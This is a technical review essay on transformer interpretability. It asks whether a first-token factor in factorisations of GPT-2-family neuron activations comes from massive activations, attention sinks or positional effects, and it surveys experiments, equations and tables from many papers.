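Rescaling every row to length 1 removes the influence of size. *Robust computation of linear models by convex relaxation* (2012) recommends this "simple but powerful" step because even its own robust method can be sensitive to very large outliers. With 35 rows of equal length, Theorem 1 guarantees the first position's direction only 1/35 of the total, or about 3 per cent, unless other rows are aligned with it.

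The drawback of rescaling is that rows with almost no activity count as much as any other. *Robust Orthogonal Complement Principal Component Analysis* (2014) gives an example in which two points very close to the centre tip the rescaled fit towards the wrong direction. Rescaling can also help a first position that has a short row. Before rescaling, a first token with activations (0, 0, 1) has a squared norm of 1, against 12 for the commas and 8 for the digits. After rescaling, the figures are 1, 3 and 2. The first token's is still the smallest, but in a text with a single comma and a single digit, all three would be equal.

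Other robust methods keep the squared error and add a separate term for outliers. *Online Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with Outliers* (2016) describes these as the second main family, alongside methods that change the loss. Here the model becomes X ≈ SP + O, with a penalty that can keep most rows of O at zero. A very long first row can then go into O, leaving the k factors free for the rest of the text. An analyst who looked only at the factors would find none for the first position, even though the method had separated it into O.

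## Do massive activations explain the factor?

In many transformers, a massive activation makes the first token's residual vector far longer than any other token's. A factorisation that minimises squared error should give such a long vector its own component, so massive activations are an obvious possible cause of the first-position factor. But they occur in the residual stream, and Alammar factorised the activations of feed-forward neurons, which receive the stream only after layer normalisation.

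### How the first token's vector becomes so long

Sun, Chen and colleagues gave the first systematic account in a 2024 paper, running 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens through a range of models. They found massive activations in a few fixed channels, such as 2100 and 4743 in LLaMA2-13B. The values appear abruptly after one early layer, stay almost constant through the middle layers and shrink in the last few. They hardly depend on the text. The largest in LLaMA2-13B averaged −1,277.5 over the 100 sequences, with a standard deviation of 14.6.

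In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, massive activations occur only at the first token. LLaMA2-7B also has them at the first full stop or line break, and some other models have them at words such as "and" and "of".

The models depend on these values. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the two in LLaMA2-13B to zero at the layer where they first appear, the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text rose from 4.88 to 5,729. When they instead replaced the values with their averages over many texts, perplexity stayed at 4.88, so the model makes no use of the values' small variations.

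From here on, layer numbers start at 0, as Alammar's do. With this numbering, the massive activation in LLaMA2-7B comes from layer 1, which Sun, Chen and colleagues call layer 2. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the same place block 4 because they count attention and feed-forward blocks separately.

The latter group worked out how that block, which they call a "step-up" block, produces the value. It adds an extreme value to a few channels of the residual stream. The value persists because later blocks only add to the stream, and their contributions to those channels are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end of the model, a "step-down" block cancels the value by adding one of similar size with the opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B, the step-down block is the feed-forward block of layer 30, the second-to-last layer.

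The step-up block is gated, and one of the two numbers multiplied in each neuron first passes through SiLU, a smooth function similar to GELU. For the affected tokens in LLaMA2-7B, SiLU leaves its inputs nearly unchanged, so each neuron is roughly a product of two linear functions of the normalised input h. The block's output in channel k is then a quadratic function of h,

output_k ≈ hᵀS_k h,

where S_k is a symmetric matrix computed from the block's weights. In the channels that become massive, S_k has one eigenvalue λ_k far larger than the rest. If s is the corresponding direction, with length 1, then

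output_k ≈ λ_k (s·h)² = λ_k d cos²θ,

where d is the number of channels and θ is the angle between h and s. The second step holds because normalisation gives h a length of √d. A token whose cosine with s is 0.8 therefore gets 64 times the output of a token whose cosine is 0.1.

All the affected channels share nearly the same direction s, so they become large together and in nearly fixed ratios. As a result, the affected tokens also end up with almost the same vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of such tokens differ before the step-up block and have cosine similarities close to 1 after it. (Why the first token's vector points along s to begin with is a question about what attention does at that position.)

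Massive activations don't require gated blocks, which GPT-2 lacks. The same researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different feed-forward designs. The largest activation was 3,818 with gated blocks and 3,369 with plain GELU blocks like GPT-2's. With a single linear layer in place of each feed-forward block, it was only 688 and built up gradually over several layers.

### One layer or one channel?

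*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations to one layer in each model. It examines Qwen3-4B, which has no BOS token, in detail. In that model, the first token's vector has an ordinary length until the layer the paper numbers 7, where it becomes hundreds of times longer. The paper attributes part of this jump to layer normalisation, which rescales each vector and then multiplies each channel by a learned weight. In this layer, the first token's vector is concentrated in channels with large weights, so it enters the feed-forward block longer than the other tokens' vectors. The feed-forward block then does most of the amplification.

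Massive activations probably don't arise in a single layer in every model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues list two step-up blocks for Qwen2.5 7B, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that massive activations develop in more than one stage in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, argue that a single channel of the feed-forward block's normalised input controls the effect. They gave LLaMA-3.2-1B sequences of five random tokens and examined the input to layer 1's feed-forward block. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 in channel 894 and less than 2 in every other channel. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.1 in channel 894. When the researchers fed the block random vectors instead, it produced massive activations if they put the largest entry in channel 894, but not if they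 put it in channel 0 or 1742.

They also prove that if the value x in this channel is large enough, the output approaches x² times a fixed vector. This vector is a weighted sum of the directions that the block's neurons write into the residual stream. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one neuron accounts for 99.98 per cent of the squared weights in that sum. In the five other models they studied, two or three neurons dominate.

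Mao and colleagues dispute the assumption that SiLU leaves its inputs nearly unchanged. They measured the cosine similarity between its inputs and outputs at the first token and found 0.97 in LLaMA2-7B, but only 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.30 in QwQ-32B. Of the six models, only LLaMA2-7B roughly satisfied the assumption, and it is the model for which Sun, Canziani and colleagues derived the amplifier. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about which other models the derivation applies to. In both accounts, the output has a fixed direction and grows with the square of one quantity, and these are the properties that matter for a factorisation.

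The single-channel account also has a gap, because the rest of the first token's vector probably contributes to the attention that token receives. Mao and colleagues overwrote channel 894 at the first token of ten sentences and measured how much attention the token received in the next layer. Its share stayed near 0.89 for every value from −2.5 upwards, including zero, which is an ordinary value for other tokens.

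### Channel 447 in GPT-2 small

Neither the single-layer study nor the single-channel study analyses GPT-2. In GPT-2 small, the massive activation is mainly in channel 447, which reaches about 3,000 at the first position. Activations at later positions are typically about 100 times smaller. This fits earlier work that Sun, Chen and colleagues review. Timkey and van Schijndel reported GPT-2 channels with magnitudes of up to 3,000 in 2021, and Heimersheim and Turner found in 2023 that the first token's norm grows much faster than that of other tokens.

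Most of the rise happens in the feed-forward block of layer 2, the third of the model's twelve layers. Only a few of the block's 3,072 neurons are strongly active at the first position. Their weights to channel 447 are unusually large and push the channel in the same direction, as does the block's bias, a constant added at every position. These details come from a prompt that began with GPT-2's end-of-text token. Ordinary first tokens probably behave similarly, since Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations at GPT-2's first token without adding a special one.

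### What happens in the residual stream

Good evidence links massive activations to a dominant component in the residual stream. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran six models, from Pythia 410M to LLaMA3 8B, on the 7,500 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K training set. At each layer they measured the norm of the first token's vector, the entropy of the singular values, and the sink rate. The sink rate is the share of attention heads in which the first position receives at least 0.3 of the attention on average.

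Changes in the first token's norm correlated with entropy at r = −0.9 ± 0.18 across models, and the norm correlated with the sink rate at r = 0.58 ± 0.25. LLaMA3 8B weakened the correlations because its first token has a very large norm in almost every layer, so the norm changes little.

Theorem 1 makes the first correlation less surprising, because a long enough row forces down the entropy of any matrix. The useful finding is that the first rows in real models are long enough. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the first token's squared norm almost equals both the top squared singular value and the squared norm of the whole matrix. No similar theorem connects the norm with the sink rate, so the weaker second correlation is purely empirical.

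Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report singular values, but not how strong the top component is at each position. When the first row contains nearly all the squared norm, though, the top component must be strong there and comparatively close to zero elsewhere, as in the earlier example of one very long row. An SVD of the residual stream should therefore produce a first-position factor in the middle layers of such a model, but not necessarily before the step-up block or after the step-down block. In LLaMA2-7B, this component would probably also be active at the first full stop or line break.

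They also tested the cause directly in LLaMA3 8B by removing the first feed-forward block's output at the BOS token only, so that the residual vector received just the attention output in that layer. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02 as it normally does. The sink rate, normally between 0.85 and 1.0, fell to zero. The BOS token's norm stayed within twice that of the other tokens, compared with at least a hundred times in the unmodified model.

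So the massive activation causes the extreme dominance of one component. But even without the massive activation, the first position's row could be distinctive enough to get a smaller factor of its own, and a single entropy value cannot rule that out.

### What layer normalisation does to the large value

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) gives the activation of feed-forward neuron j as GELU(w_j·x + b_j), where w_j and b_j are its weights and bias, and x is the normalised vector. The table below shows what normalisation does to three made-up vectors with 768 channels, as in GPT-2 small. For simplicity, it leaves out the learned factors and the subtraction of the mean, which changes little here.

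| Vector | Channel 447 before | Every other channel before | Length before | Channel 447 after | Every other channel after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 3,000 | 3 | 3,001 | 27.7 | 0.03 |
| First token, smaller spike | 300 | 3 | 311 | 26.7 | 0.27 |
| Later token | 3 | 3 | 83 | 1 | 1 |

All three vectors have a length of 27.7 afterwards, so the first token's norm cannot by itself produce a long row of neuron activations. Making the spike ten times larger barely changes the value in channel 447 after normalisation. (The learned factors can bring back some difference in length. According to Sun, Chen and colleagues, other researchers found outliers among these factors in GPT-2.)

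The vector's direction survives normalisation, however. The first token's normalised vector has one very large entry and almost nothing elsewhere, while the later token's is spread over all the channels. Sun, Chen and colleagues plotted the same effect in LLaMA2-7B and in Phi-2, which uses the same kind of layer normalisation as GPT-2. In both models, the few massive values almost entirely determine the divisor, so dividing by it pushes the ordinary values towards zero.

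A massive activation could therefore still lead to a factor in the neurons in two ways. The neurons that create it could be unusually active at the first position, or neurons in later layers could respond to the unusual direction it produces.

### The neurons that create the massive activation

There is direct evidence of unusually active neurons, but not from GPT-2-family models with an ordinary first token. Oh, Shin and Oh (*House of Cards*, 2024) fed the BOS token to Llama 3 8B and recorded the median and the three largest neuron activations in every layer. A few neurons in layer 1's feed-forward block reach extreme values, and the massive activation appears in the residual stream when the block adds its output. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ablated the block one layer earlier in the same model. Both results could be right if the earlier block's output moves the vector towards the direction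 that the later block amplifies, but neither group tested this.

Oh and colleagues then set the incoming weights of the five most active neurons to zero. Average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks fell from 73.0 to 39.4 per cent. When they instead kept those five and zeroed the incoming weights of every other neuron in the block, accuracy was still 71.0 per cent, so the five neurons provide nearly all of the block's contribution to performance on these tasks.

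The measurements cover only the BOS token, so they don't show how active the same neurons are at other positions. The neurons must be much less active at positions without a massive activation, because the same outgoing weights would otherwise produce one. A factorisation of this block's neurons should therefore isolate the BOS token, but this is an inference, since the paper doesn't factorise anything.

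We can estimate how active such neurons must be in GPT-2 small. Let a be the row of neuron activations at the first position in layer 2, and let w be the vector of weights from those neurons to channel 447. If we ignore the bias, a·w must be about 3,000, so the norm of a is at least 3,000 divided by the norm of w. If w had norm 10, for example, a would have a norm of at least 300 and a squared norm of at least 90,000. Layer normalisation limits the input to the neurons, but large incoming weights can still make a few of them very active.

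Step-down blocks could add to the effect, because cancelling a value of 3,000 takes an equally large output. In a matrix that covers all layers, the first row may therefore have very large entries from both the layer that creates the massive activation and the layer that removes it.

The two-factor run on Alammar's counting sequence is evidence against at least the simplest form of this explanation, because a few extreme neurons should have been enough to isolate the first token. But the neurons that create DistilGPT2's massive activation may be only moderately active and have large outgoing weights, or the NMF routine may have missed the best fit. Looking at the raw activations of the first row would settle the question.

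### The same vector in every later layer

The other route needs no extreme neurons. After the step-up block, the first token enters every feed-forward block as nearly the same vector, until a late block removes the massive activation. Suppose a neuron in the made-up example has weights of similar size with random signs. Channel 447 then contributes about 36 times as much to the neuron's input as the other 767 channels combined. Those other channels hold the information about which word came first, so the choice of word has little effect on the neuron.

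The learned scaling factor for channel 447 could be so small that this channel also contributes little to the neuron's input. The other channels would still be close to zero, so the neuron's activation would depend mostly on its bias. Whether or not channel 447 contributes much, the activation is nearly the same for every text. Each layer has its own weights and therefore its own pattern of neurons, but all these patterns would occur together at the first position, so NMF could put them in one factor.

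There is good evidence that the first token's residual vector is nearly constant in other models. Shi and colleagues compared this vector on inputs from several tasks in Qwen3-4B. Once the massive activation had formed, the vector's length and direction stayed almost the same across inputs and across the following layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues reached the same conclusion for LLaMA2-7B. Neither group recorded which neurons this vector activates in later layers, so the fixed pattern of neurons is inferred from how the blocks compute.

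Besides having a fixed pattern, the row of neuron activations must be distinctive enough and have a large enough norm to produce a factor. The norm would be too small if most neurons responded to the constant vector with activations near zero. The normalised first vector points almost entirely along one channel, so neurons probably respond to it differently than to ordinary words, but the strength of that response has to be measured.

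This explanation fits Alammar's examples somewhat better than extreme neurons do. A row of ordinary length but unusual direction can easily have no factor of its own when there are two factors, yet have one when there are five. Because GPT-2's massive activations occur only at the first token, no other position would share that factor. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break probably would share it.

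### Neurons that respond to position

Researchers have also looked for neurons that respond to position, without starting from massive activations. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) comes closest to finding the kind of neuron that a first-position factor would need. While studying neurons that never seemed to activate, its authors noticed some that stay silent on diverse data except at a few of the first positions. They then searched for positional neurons more generally, using the mutual information between a neuron's activity and the token's position,

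I = (1/T) Σ [f_p log(f_p/f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p)/(1 − f))], summed over the positions p,

where T is the number of positions, f_p is how often the neuron is active at position p, and f is how often it is active overall. They counted a neuron as positional if I was above 0.05.

This threshold suits neurons that are active across a whole region of the text. A neuron that is always active in the first half and only there scores 0.69 with natural logarithms. But a neuron that is always active at the first position and only there scores about 0.01 in texts of 1,000 tokens, because it is inactive almost everywhere and knowing that it is inactive reveals little about position. The search would miss such a neuron in long texts. Neurons that pass the threshold are better candidates for Alammar's factors for the beginning, middle and end of a text.

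The measure also does not account for how strongly a neuron is active. A neuron that is weakly active everywhere and a hundred times more active at the first position would score zero, even though it could contribute a great deal to a first-position factor.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* looks for neurons that recur across GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds, five small and five medium. Some of the neurons it describes control how strongly certain heads attend to the BOS token. These neurons act at the later positions that attend to BOS, so they are not evidence of neurons active at the first position.

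### A factor in layer 0

The first-token factor that Alammar found in the layer 0 neurons for *Notes from Underground* is hard to explain by a massive activation. In GPT-2 small, channel 447 jumps in the feed-forward block of layer 2, after layer 0 has run, so the layer 0 neurons can't be responding to the massive value. They also aren't the neurons that create it.

Massive activations could still explain the factor if Alammar's model, DistilGPT2, creates its massive activation in layer 0, because the factor could then consist of the neurons that produce it. DistilGPT2 has half as many layers as GPT-2 small, and none of the studies above shows where its massive activation begins. If it doesn't begin in layer 0, the cause must lie in what that layer's neurons receive, which is the token's embedding, the vector that GPT-2 adds for the first position, and the output of a single attention block.

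## Do attention sinks explain the factor?

Later positions in a transformer often put much of their attention on the first position. This attention sink is the main alternative to massive activations as a cause of the first-position factor. It is an obvious candidate because GPT-2 models have sinks at the same token that the factor isolates. A head can attend strongly to that token from every later position only if the token's key differs from other keys. Factorisation picks out rows that differ from the rest, so a token distinctive enough to draw attention throughout a text might also get its own factor.

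### Why heads attend to the first token

Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the head can't give every token zero weight, even when none is relevant. It can still keep its output small by putting nearly all its weight on a token with a short value vector. Suppose ordinary value vectors have length 1 and the first token's has length 0.1. With 95 per cent of the weight on the first token, the head's output has a length of at most 0.145, so the head adds very little to the residual stream.

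Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measure a sink by the average weight that position k receives from itself and all later positions,

α_k = (1/(T − k + 1)) Σ A_{i,k}, summed over i from k to T,

where A_{i,k} is the weight that position i puts on position k, and T is the number of positions. In the made-up head below, the first token's score is (1 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.7)/4 = 0.8, while the score of "cat" is 0.13.

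| Attention from | to The | to cat | to sat | to down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| sat | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| down | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A score above 0.3 counts as a sink, the same threshold used for the sink rate. Gu and colleagues found a sink at the first token in 77 per cent of the heads in GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model. The figure was still 70 per cent for random strings of tokens.

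Researchers describe the purpose of sinks in several ways. Xiao and colleagues suggested in 2023 that models dump unnecessary attention on particular tokens. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent over-mixing, where the vectors at different positions could become too similar to be useful after many layers of attention. A sink with a short value vector reduces this mixing.

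In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) studied sinks in a toy task. Each sequence begins with a BOS token, and most of the characters after it are drawn at random using the letter-pair frequencies of Shakespeare's text. After a trigger character (t, e or a space), the sequence instead repeats the character before the trigger. In a transformer with one layer and one head, the feed-forward block learned the letter-pair frequencies and the head learned the copying. At a trigger, the head attended to the preceding character. Everywhere else it had nothing to copy and attended to the BOS token, which had the shortest value vector in the sequence.

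Guo and colleagues call the head active in the first case and dormant in the second. They found a similar head in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia text. They also argue that sinks and short value vectors reinforce each other during training. Roughly, a short value vector makes the BOS token a safer place for unneeded attention, and the extra attention then makes it more useful to shorten the vector further.

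Gu and colleagues emphasise the key more. In LLaMA3 8B, the first token's keys are much shorter than other tokens' keys, which should lower its attention scores. Its scores are still high because its key is much more closely aligned with later tokens' queries. They compare the key to a bias, a learned constant that absorbs attention and contributes almost nothing to the output.

These accounts are compatible. A factorisation depends on how the sink affects the rows of the matrix, whichever account of the sink's purpose is right.

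### What a sink does to each activation matrix

Receiving attention doesn't change the first position's own activations. Because of the causal mask, its row in every activation matrix doesn't depend on later tokens. The word "The" has the same row when it is the whole input, with no later positions to form a sink, as when it starts a long passage. In a single run of the model, a sink therefore can't change the first row's length or direction.

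A sink can also change the later rows, which affects the factors because they depend on how the rows compare. But this change may make a first-position factor less likely. If sinks prevent over-mixing, the later rows would be more alike without them, so fewer factors would be enough for those rows and the first position would get its own factor at a smaller k.

| Matrix | How a sink appears | Likely result of a factorisation |
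|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | One column has large entries in most rows | A factor that is strong at nearly every position |
| Attention outputs | Each row contains a scaled copy of the sink's value vector | A factor spread over the text, weak if the value vector is short |
| Keys | The first row is short and has an unusual direction | A first-position factor at larger k, or after rescaling the rows |
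| Values | The first row is short | Probably no first-position factor |
| Residual stream and neurons | The sink has no direct effect on the first row | Depends on the activations that training has given the first position |

The attention weights are the clearest case. For the made-up head, a good factor has the pattern (1, 0, 0, 0) and the strengths 1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. The pattern isolates the first token as a target of attention, but the strengths are high throughout the text. In a first-position factor, the strengths would have to be high only at the first token.

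The same thing happens in a head's outputs, which are the product of the weights A and the table of value vectors V. This product is a sum over positions,

AV = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼᵀ,

where aⱼ is column j of the attention weights and vⱼ is the value vector at position j. The sink contributes a₁v₁ᵀ, a component with strengths of 1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 again. Suppose all four value vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The sink's component then accounts for 96 per cent of the total squared norm. If the first token's value vector has length 0.1 instead, the share falls to 18 per cent. The first row of the outputs is then the shortest of the four, with a length of 0.1 compared with about 0.2 for the others, because the first token's output is just its own value vector. A working sink therefore makes a first-position factor less likely in this matrix.

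Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, measured this component in real models. If the value vectors point in all directions equally, the expected matrix of dot products between output rows is proportional to AAᵀ, so a column with large weights tends to produce a large singular value, or "spike". They tested this prediction on sixteen texts of 512 tokens in a Qwen model with a billion parameters. At each layer, they compared the attention columns of up to eight of the most-attended positions with the strengths of the leading component. The overlap was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance would give about 0.003. SVD of these outputs would therefore often give a leading component whose strength across the text follows attention to the sinks.

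Preprocessing changes this result greatly. When Kim and colleagues subtracted each channel's mean and rescaled the channels, the overlap in the same model was only 0.062, probably partly because a sink's component is nearly constant across positions, so centring removes most of it. They also shuffled the value vectors among the positions while keeping the attention weights fixed, which raised the overlap to 0.196. The increase makes sense if the sinks' own value vectors are unusually short.

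For keys, the factorisation method could matter as much as the preprocessing. In GPT-2 small, channel 447 (the channel with the massive activation) pushes the first token's key in one direction, and most later keys have a negative dot product with that direction. SVD can partly fit the first key and these later keys with a single component that is positive at the first token and negative elsewhere. Semi-NMF can't, so it is more likely to need a separate factor for the first token. But the first key has a small norm, so leaving it out adds little squared error.

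For the residual stream and the neurons, a sink has no such direct effect, but it is some evidence about the stream. In GPT-2, a position's key depends only on its own normalised vector, so the first token needs a distinctive vector to have a distinctive key. But that vector's difference from the others could be small in squared error, because the key weights can amplify it.

### The route through training

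A sink could still cause a first-position factor indirectly, by changing what the model learns. If heads need a place for unneeded attention, training will favour weights that give the first token a distinctive key and a short value vector. The key and value vectors are both computed from the token's residual vector, so training can shape that vector and the neurons that contribute to it.

This could include the neurons of layer 0. The indirect route therefore fits Alammar's factor for *Notes from Underground* better than a massive activation does, because GPT-2 small's massive activation begins in layer 2. But the explanation doesn't predict which neurons should be active at the first position or how strongly, so almost any first-position factor would be consistent with it.

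The best evidence for this route comes from models that don't need sinks. Gu and colleagues trained Llama-like models with about 60 million parameters on 5 billion tokens. With softmax, 18.18 per cent of heads had a sink at the first token. They replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score separately into a number between 0 and 1, so the weights no longer had to add up to 1. The share of heads with a sink fell to 0.44 per cent. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, it rose to 30.24 per cent. Prediction error was almost the same in all three models.

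The model without this division also had no massive activations. The same was true at a billion parameters, where the share of heads with a sink fell from 45.11 to 2.46 per cent. Removing the need for sinks removed massive activations too, as the indirect route predicts. This doesn't prove that one causes the other, because the requirement that weights add up to 1 could cause both.

Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, propose a specific link. During training, the gradient at a vector measures how the prediction error would change if the vector changed. For the value vector at position s, a head's gradient is

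∇_{v_s} L = Σₜ a_{ts} gₜ,

where L is the prediction error, a_{ts} is the attention from position t to position s, and gₜ is the gradient at the head's output at position t. A position that receives a lot of attention therefore collects gradients from the whole text. In the made-up head, the weights on "The" add up to 3.2 and those on "cat" to 0.4. If the gradients at the four outputs were equal, the gradient at the first value vector would be eight times as large as the one at "cat".

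Layer normalisation can reduce the large gradients that the sink produces, because it shrinks gradients more when the vector it rescales is longer. A residual vector a hundred times as long passes back a gradient about a hundred times smaller. Chen and Yao therefore suggest that massive activations develop because they protect the first token's residual vector from these large gradients.

To test this, they trained models of about 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters with a modification called V-scale, which multiplies each value vector v by

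‖v‖²/(‖v‖² + C),

where C is a positive number that each head learns. With C = 0.1, a vector of length 1 keeps 91 per cent of its length and a vector of length 0.1 keeps only 9 per cent. Gradients through short value vectors shrink as well. The modified models kept their sinks, while the first token's residual vectors and feed-forward outputs became clearly smaller. Chen and Yao show these results as curves and give no table of sizes.

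The experiment supports the gradient explanation but doesn't isolate it, because V-scale also changes the forward computation. A massive activation might help partly by making the first token's value vector short. V-scale shortens that vector further by itself, so a massive activation would be less useful even if gradients weren't a cause.

The optimiser probably matters too. In Guo and colleagues' toy task, replacing Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, with plain stochastic gradient descent removed the very long residual vectors. If sinks lead to massive activations in training, they may do so only under certain training methods.

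### Sinks without massive activations, and the reverse

Massive activations and attention sinks are hard to separate in trained models. In LLaMA3 8B, for example, removing the massive activation also removed the sink. But this shows only how a finished model produces its sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that, with changes to the normalisation and the training conditions, either effect could occur without the other.

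| Change to the standard model | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| The same, but with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Twice as much training data | 63.3% | 1,848 | 9.5 |
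| Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| Training only on predictions at positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 7,193 | 10.6 |

The extra normalisation limits how much a block can add to the residual stream, which prevents values in the thousands from building up. DynamicTanh squashes each channel separately, so one huge channel can't push the others towards zero. The first token remained a sink in these models, so massive activations aren't necessary for sinks.

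If the largest activation accounts for most of the first row's length, reducing that activation from 3,818 to 520 divides the row's squared norm by about 54, and reducing it to 92 divides the squared norm by about 1,700. An SVD of the residual stream should then isolate the first position much less readily, even though about as many heads attend to it as before. Sun, Canziani and colleagues didn't factorise the activations, so this is a prediction.

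The models trained only on predictions late in the text show the opposite pattern, with larger massive activations and far fewer sinks. These results rule out a simple link between the number of sinks and the size of massive activations, but not the gradient explanation. The gradient depends on the total attention that the first token receives, and a head below the 0.3 threshold can still contribute a lot to that total. An average weight of 0.1 over 4,096 positions adds up to 410, more than the 179 from an average of 0.7 over 256 positions.

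Where an analyst records the residual stream can matter as much as the architecture. Gu and colleagues also trained a model that normalises the stream itself after each block. It still had sinks in 13.54 per cent of heads, but its massive activations appeared only before the normalisation. An SVD could therefore show a dominant first-position component in activations recorded just before that step and none in those recorded just after.

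Two experiments on GPT-2 small are closer to Alammar's case. The first changed the value in channel 447 at the BOS token by 0.1, just after normalisation. From layer 4 on, raising the value increased attention to the BOS token in 99.9 per cent of the combinations of head and later position, and lowering it had the opposite effect, though the test used only one short prompt. So within a run of the model, the unusual vector at the first position strengthens the sink. If the same vector also activates an unusual set of neurons, the sink and the first-position factor are two effects of one cause. They would then tend to occur together even though the sink does not help produce the factor.

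The second experiment trained a modified GPT-2 from scratch. After each feed-forward block, the model replaces the BOS token's residual vector with a vector learned for that layer. The residual values at the BOS token stayed between −3 and 3, far below the ordinary model's massive activation, and later positions still attended to it substantially. The evidence is informal, and the unmodified models trained from scratch for comparison became unstable after about 8 billion tokens. Still, the experiment shows that a GPT-2-type model can have an attention sink without a massive activation.

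In this modified model, a first-position factor could disappear from the residual stream but remain in the neurons. The residual stream has no extremely long row, so the first position should not dominate its SVD. The neurons, however, still receive the same vector at the BOS token in every text. The learned vectors are also sparse, so after normalisation they can look much like a massive activation.

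### Gates and learned sink terms

Some newer models give heads a direct way to contribute nothing. In gated attention, each head multiplies its output yᵢ at position i by numbers between 0 and 1,

ỹᵢ = σ(xᵢW) ⊙ yᵢ,

where xᵢ is the vector at that position, W is a learned matrix, σ is the sigmoid function, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. According to Kim and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues found in 2025 that such a gate reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. The Qwen3-Next models use this design.

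Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested which property of the gate matters. With a separate gate for each channel, 4.5 per cent of heads had a sink, and the largest activation was 202. When the gates were fixed after training and so didn't respond to the text, 42.2 per cent of heads had a sink, and the largest activation was 1,922. Gates thus replace sinks if they respond to the context, which is good evidence that sinks serve as a kind of off switch.

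An effective gate removes both sinks and massive activations, so if the factor disappeared in a gated model, it could have depended on either. A model with a single gate shared by all heads is more informative, because it kept sinks in 31.2 per cent of heads, about two-thirds of the usual number, while its largest activation fell by more than 90 per cent, to 316. If the factor survived in this model, it would be hard to attribute to massive activations.

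Kim and colleagues also worked out how a gate affects one component of the attention outputs. If the component has strengths sᵢ and pattern u, both scaled to length 1, the gate keeps the fraction

Σᵢ sᵢ² ‖Gᵢ ⊙ u‖²

of its squared norm, where Gᵢ lists the gate values at position i. A sink's component is spread over the text, so the gates at all the later positions affect it. For a first-position factor, only the gate at the first position would matter.

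In the gated Qwen model, the gate kept 4.7 per cent of the squared norm of components closely aligned with sinks and 4.4 per cent for weakly aligned ones, so by this measure it didn't selectively suppress the sinks. A difference appeared only after standardising the channels, when the closely aligned components kept 74 per cent of their variance and the others 94.5 per cent. An analyst who compares factors before and after a gate could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the preprocessing.

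The residual stream changes much more. Its largest value, averaged over layers, was 11,840 in the ordinary Qwen model and 87 in the gated one. Kim and colleagues found the same trend in Pythia 410M, where this value fell from 320 to 67. If the rest of the stream is similar in size in both versions, a first-position component should be much weaker in the gated models.

Gu and colleagues added a sink term to each head's softmax by giving the head an extra learned key with a value vector of zero. The head could then put attention there without adding anything to its output. With this change, about 73 per cent of heads had a sink at the extra key, none had one at the first token, and the massive activations disappeared. In another version, they put a learned token in front of every text, and both the sink and the massive activation moved to that token.

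These two designs should affect a factorisation differently. The learned token has its own row in the activation matrix, so a first-position factor would probably move to that token and leave the first real word without one. The extra key has no row, so a factorisation of the residual stream or the neurons can't assign a factor to it. If a first-position factor remained in the model with the extra key, neither a first-token sink nor a massive activation could have caused it.

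OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, use a similar term. Each head has a learned number b, and the weight from position i to position j is

exp(z_{ij}) / (exp(b) + Σₗ exp(z_{iₗ})),

where z_{ij} is the attention score. The weights can add up to less than 1, so a head no longer needs a token to absorb the remainder. The results with extra keys suggest that the first token in gpt-oss should be less unusual than in GPT-2. But b is the same for every query, whereas the score of an extra key changes with the query, so some heads might still find a sink at the first token useful.

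## Is it the position, the causal mask or the token?

Massive activations and attention sinks both begin with an unusual vector at the first token, so something must set that token apart early in the model. The positional encoding could do this by marking the token as first. The causal mask could also do it, because it lets the first token attend only to itself. The token's identity could matter too, since many models' inputs always start with the same BOS token.

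The position, the causal mask and the token usually occur together, so researchers change one and hold the others fixed. They nearly always measure attention or the length of a residual vector. None of the studies below reports factors position by position, so they give only indirect evidence about what causes a first-position factor.

### The first position vector in GPT-2

Ran-Milo and colleagues separated the position vector from the token's identity in GPT-2 small. They took 100 texts each from collections of English sentences, school mathematics problems and programming tasks, and cut every text to 40 tokens. They measured how much attention the tokens in the second half of each text paid to position 1, averaged over all heads in layers 3 to 10. The average was 0.563, compared with about 0.034 if those tokens had spread their attention equally over all available positions.

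The sink depends partly on a constant in GPT-2's attention blocks. Each head adds learned biases, b_q and b_k, to its queries and keys:

qᵢ = xᵢW_q + b_q and kⱼ = xⱼW_k + b_k,

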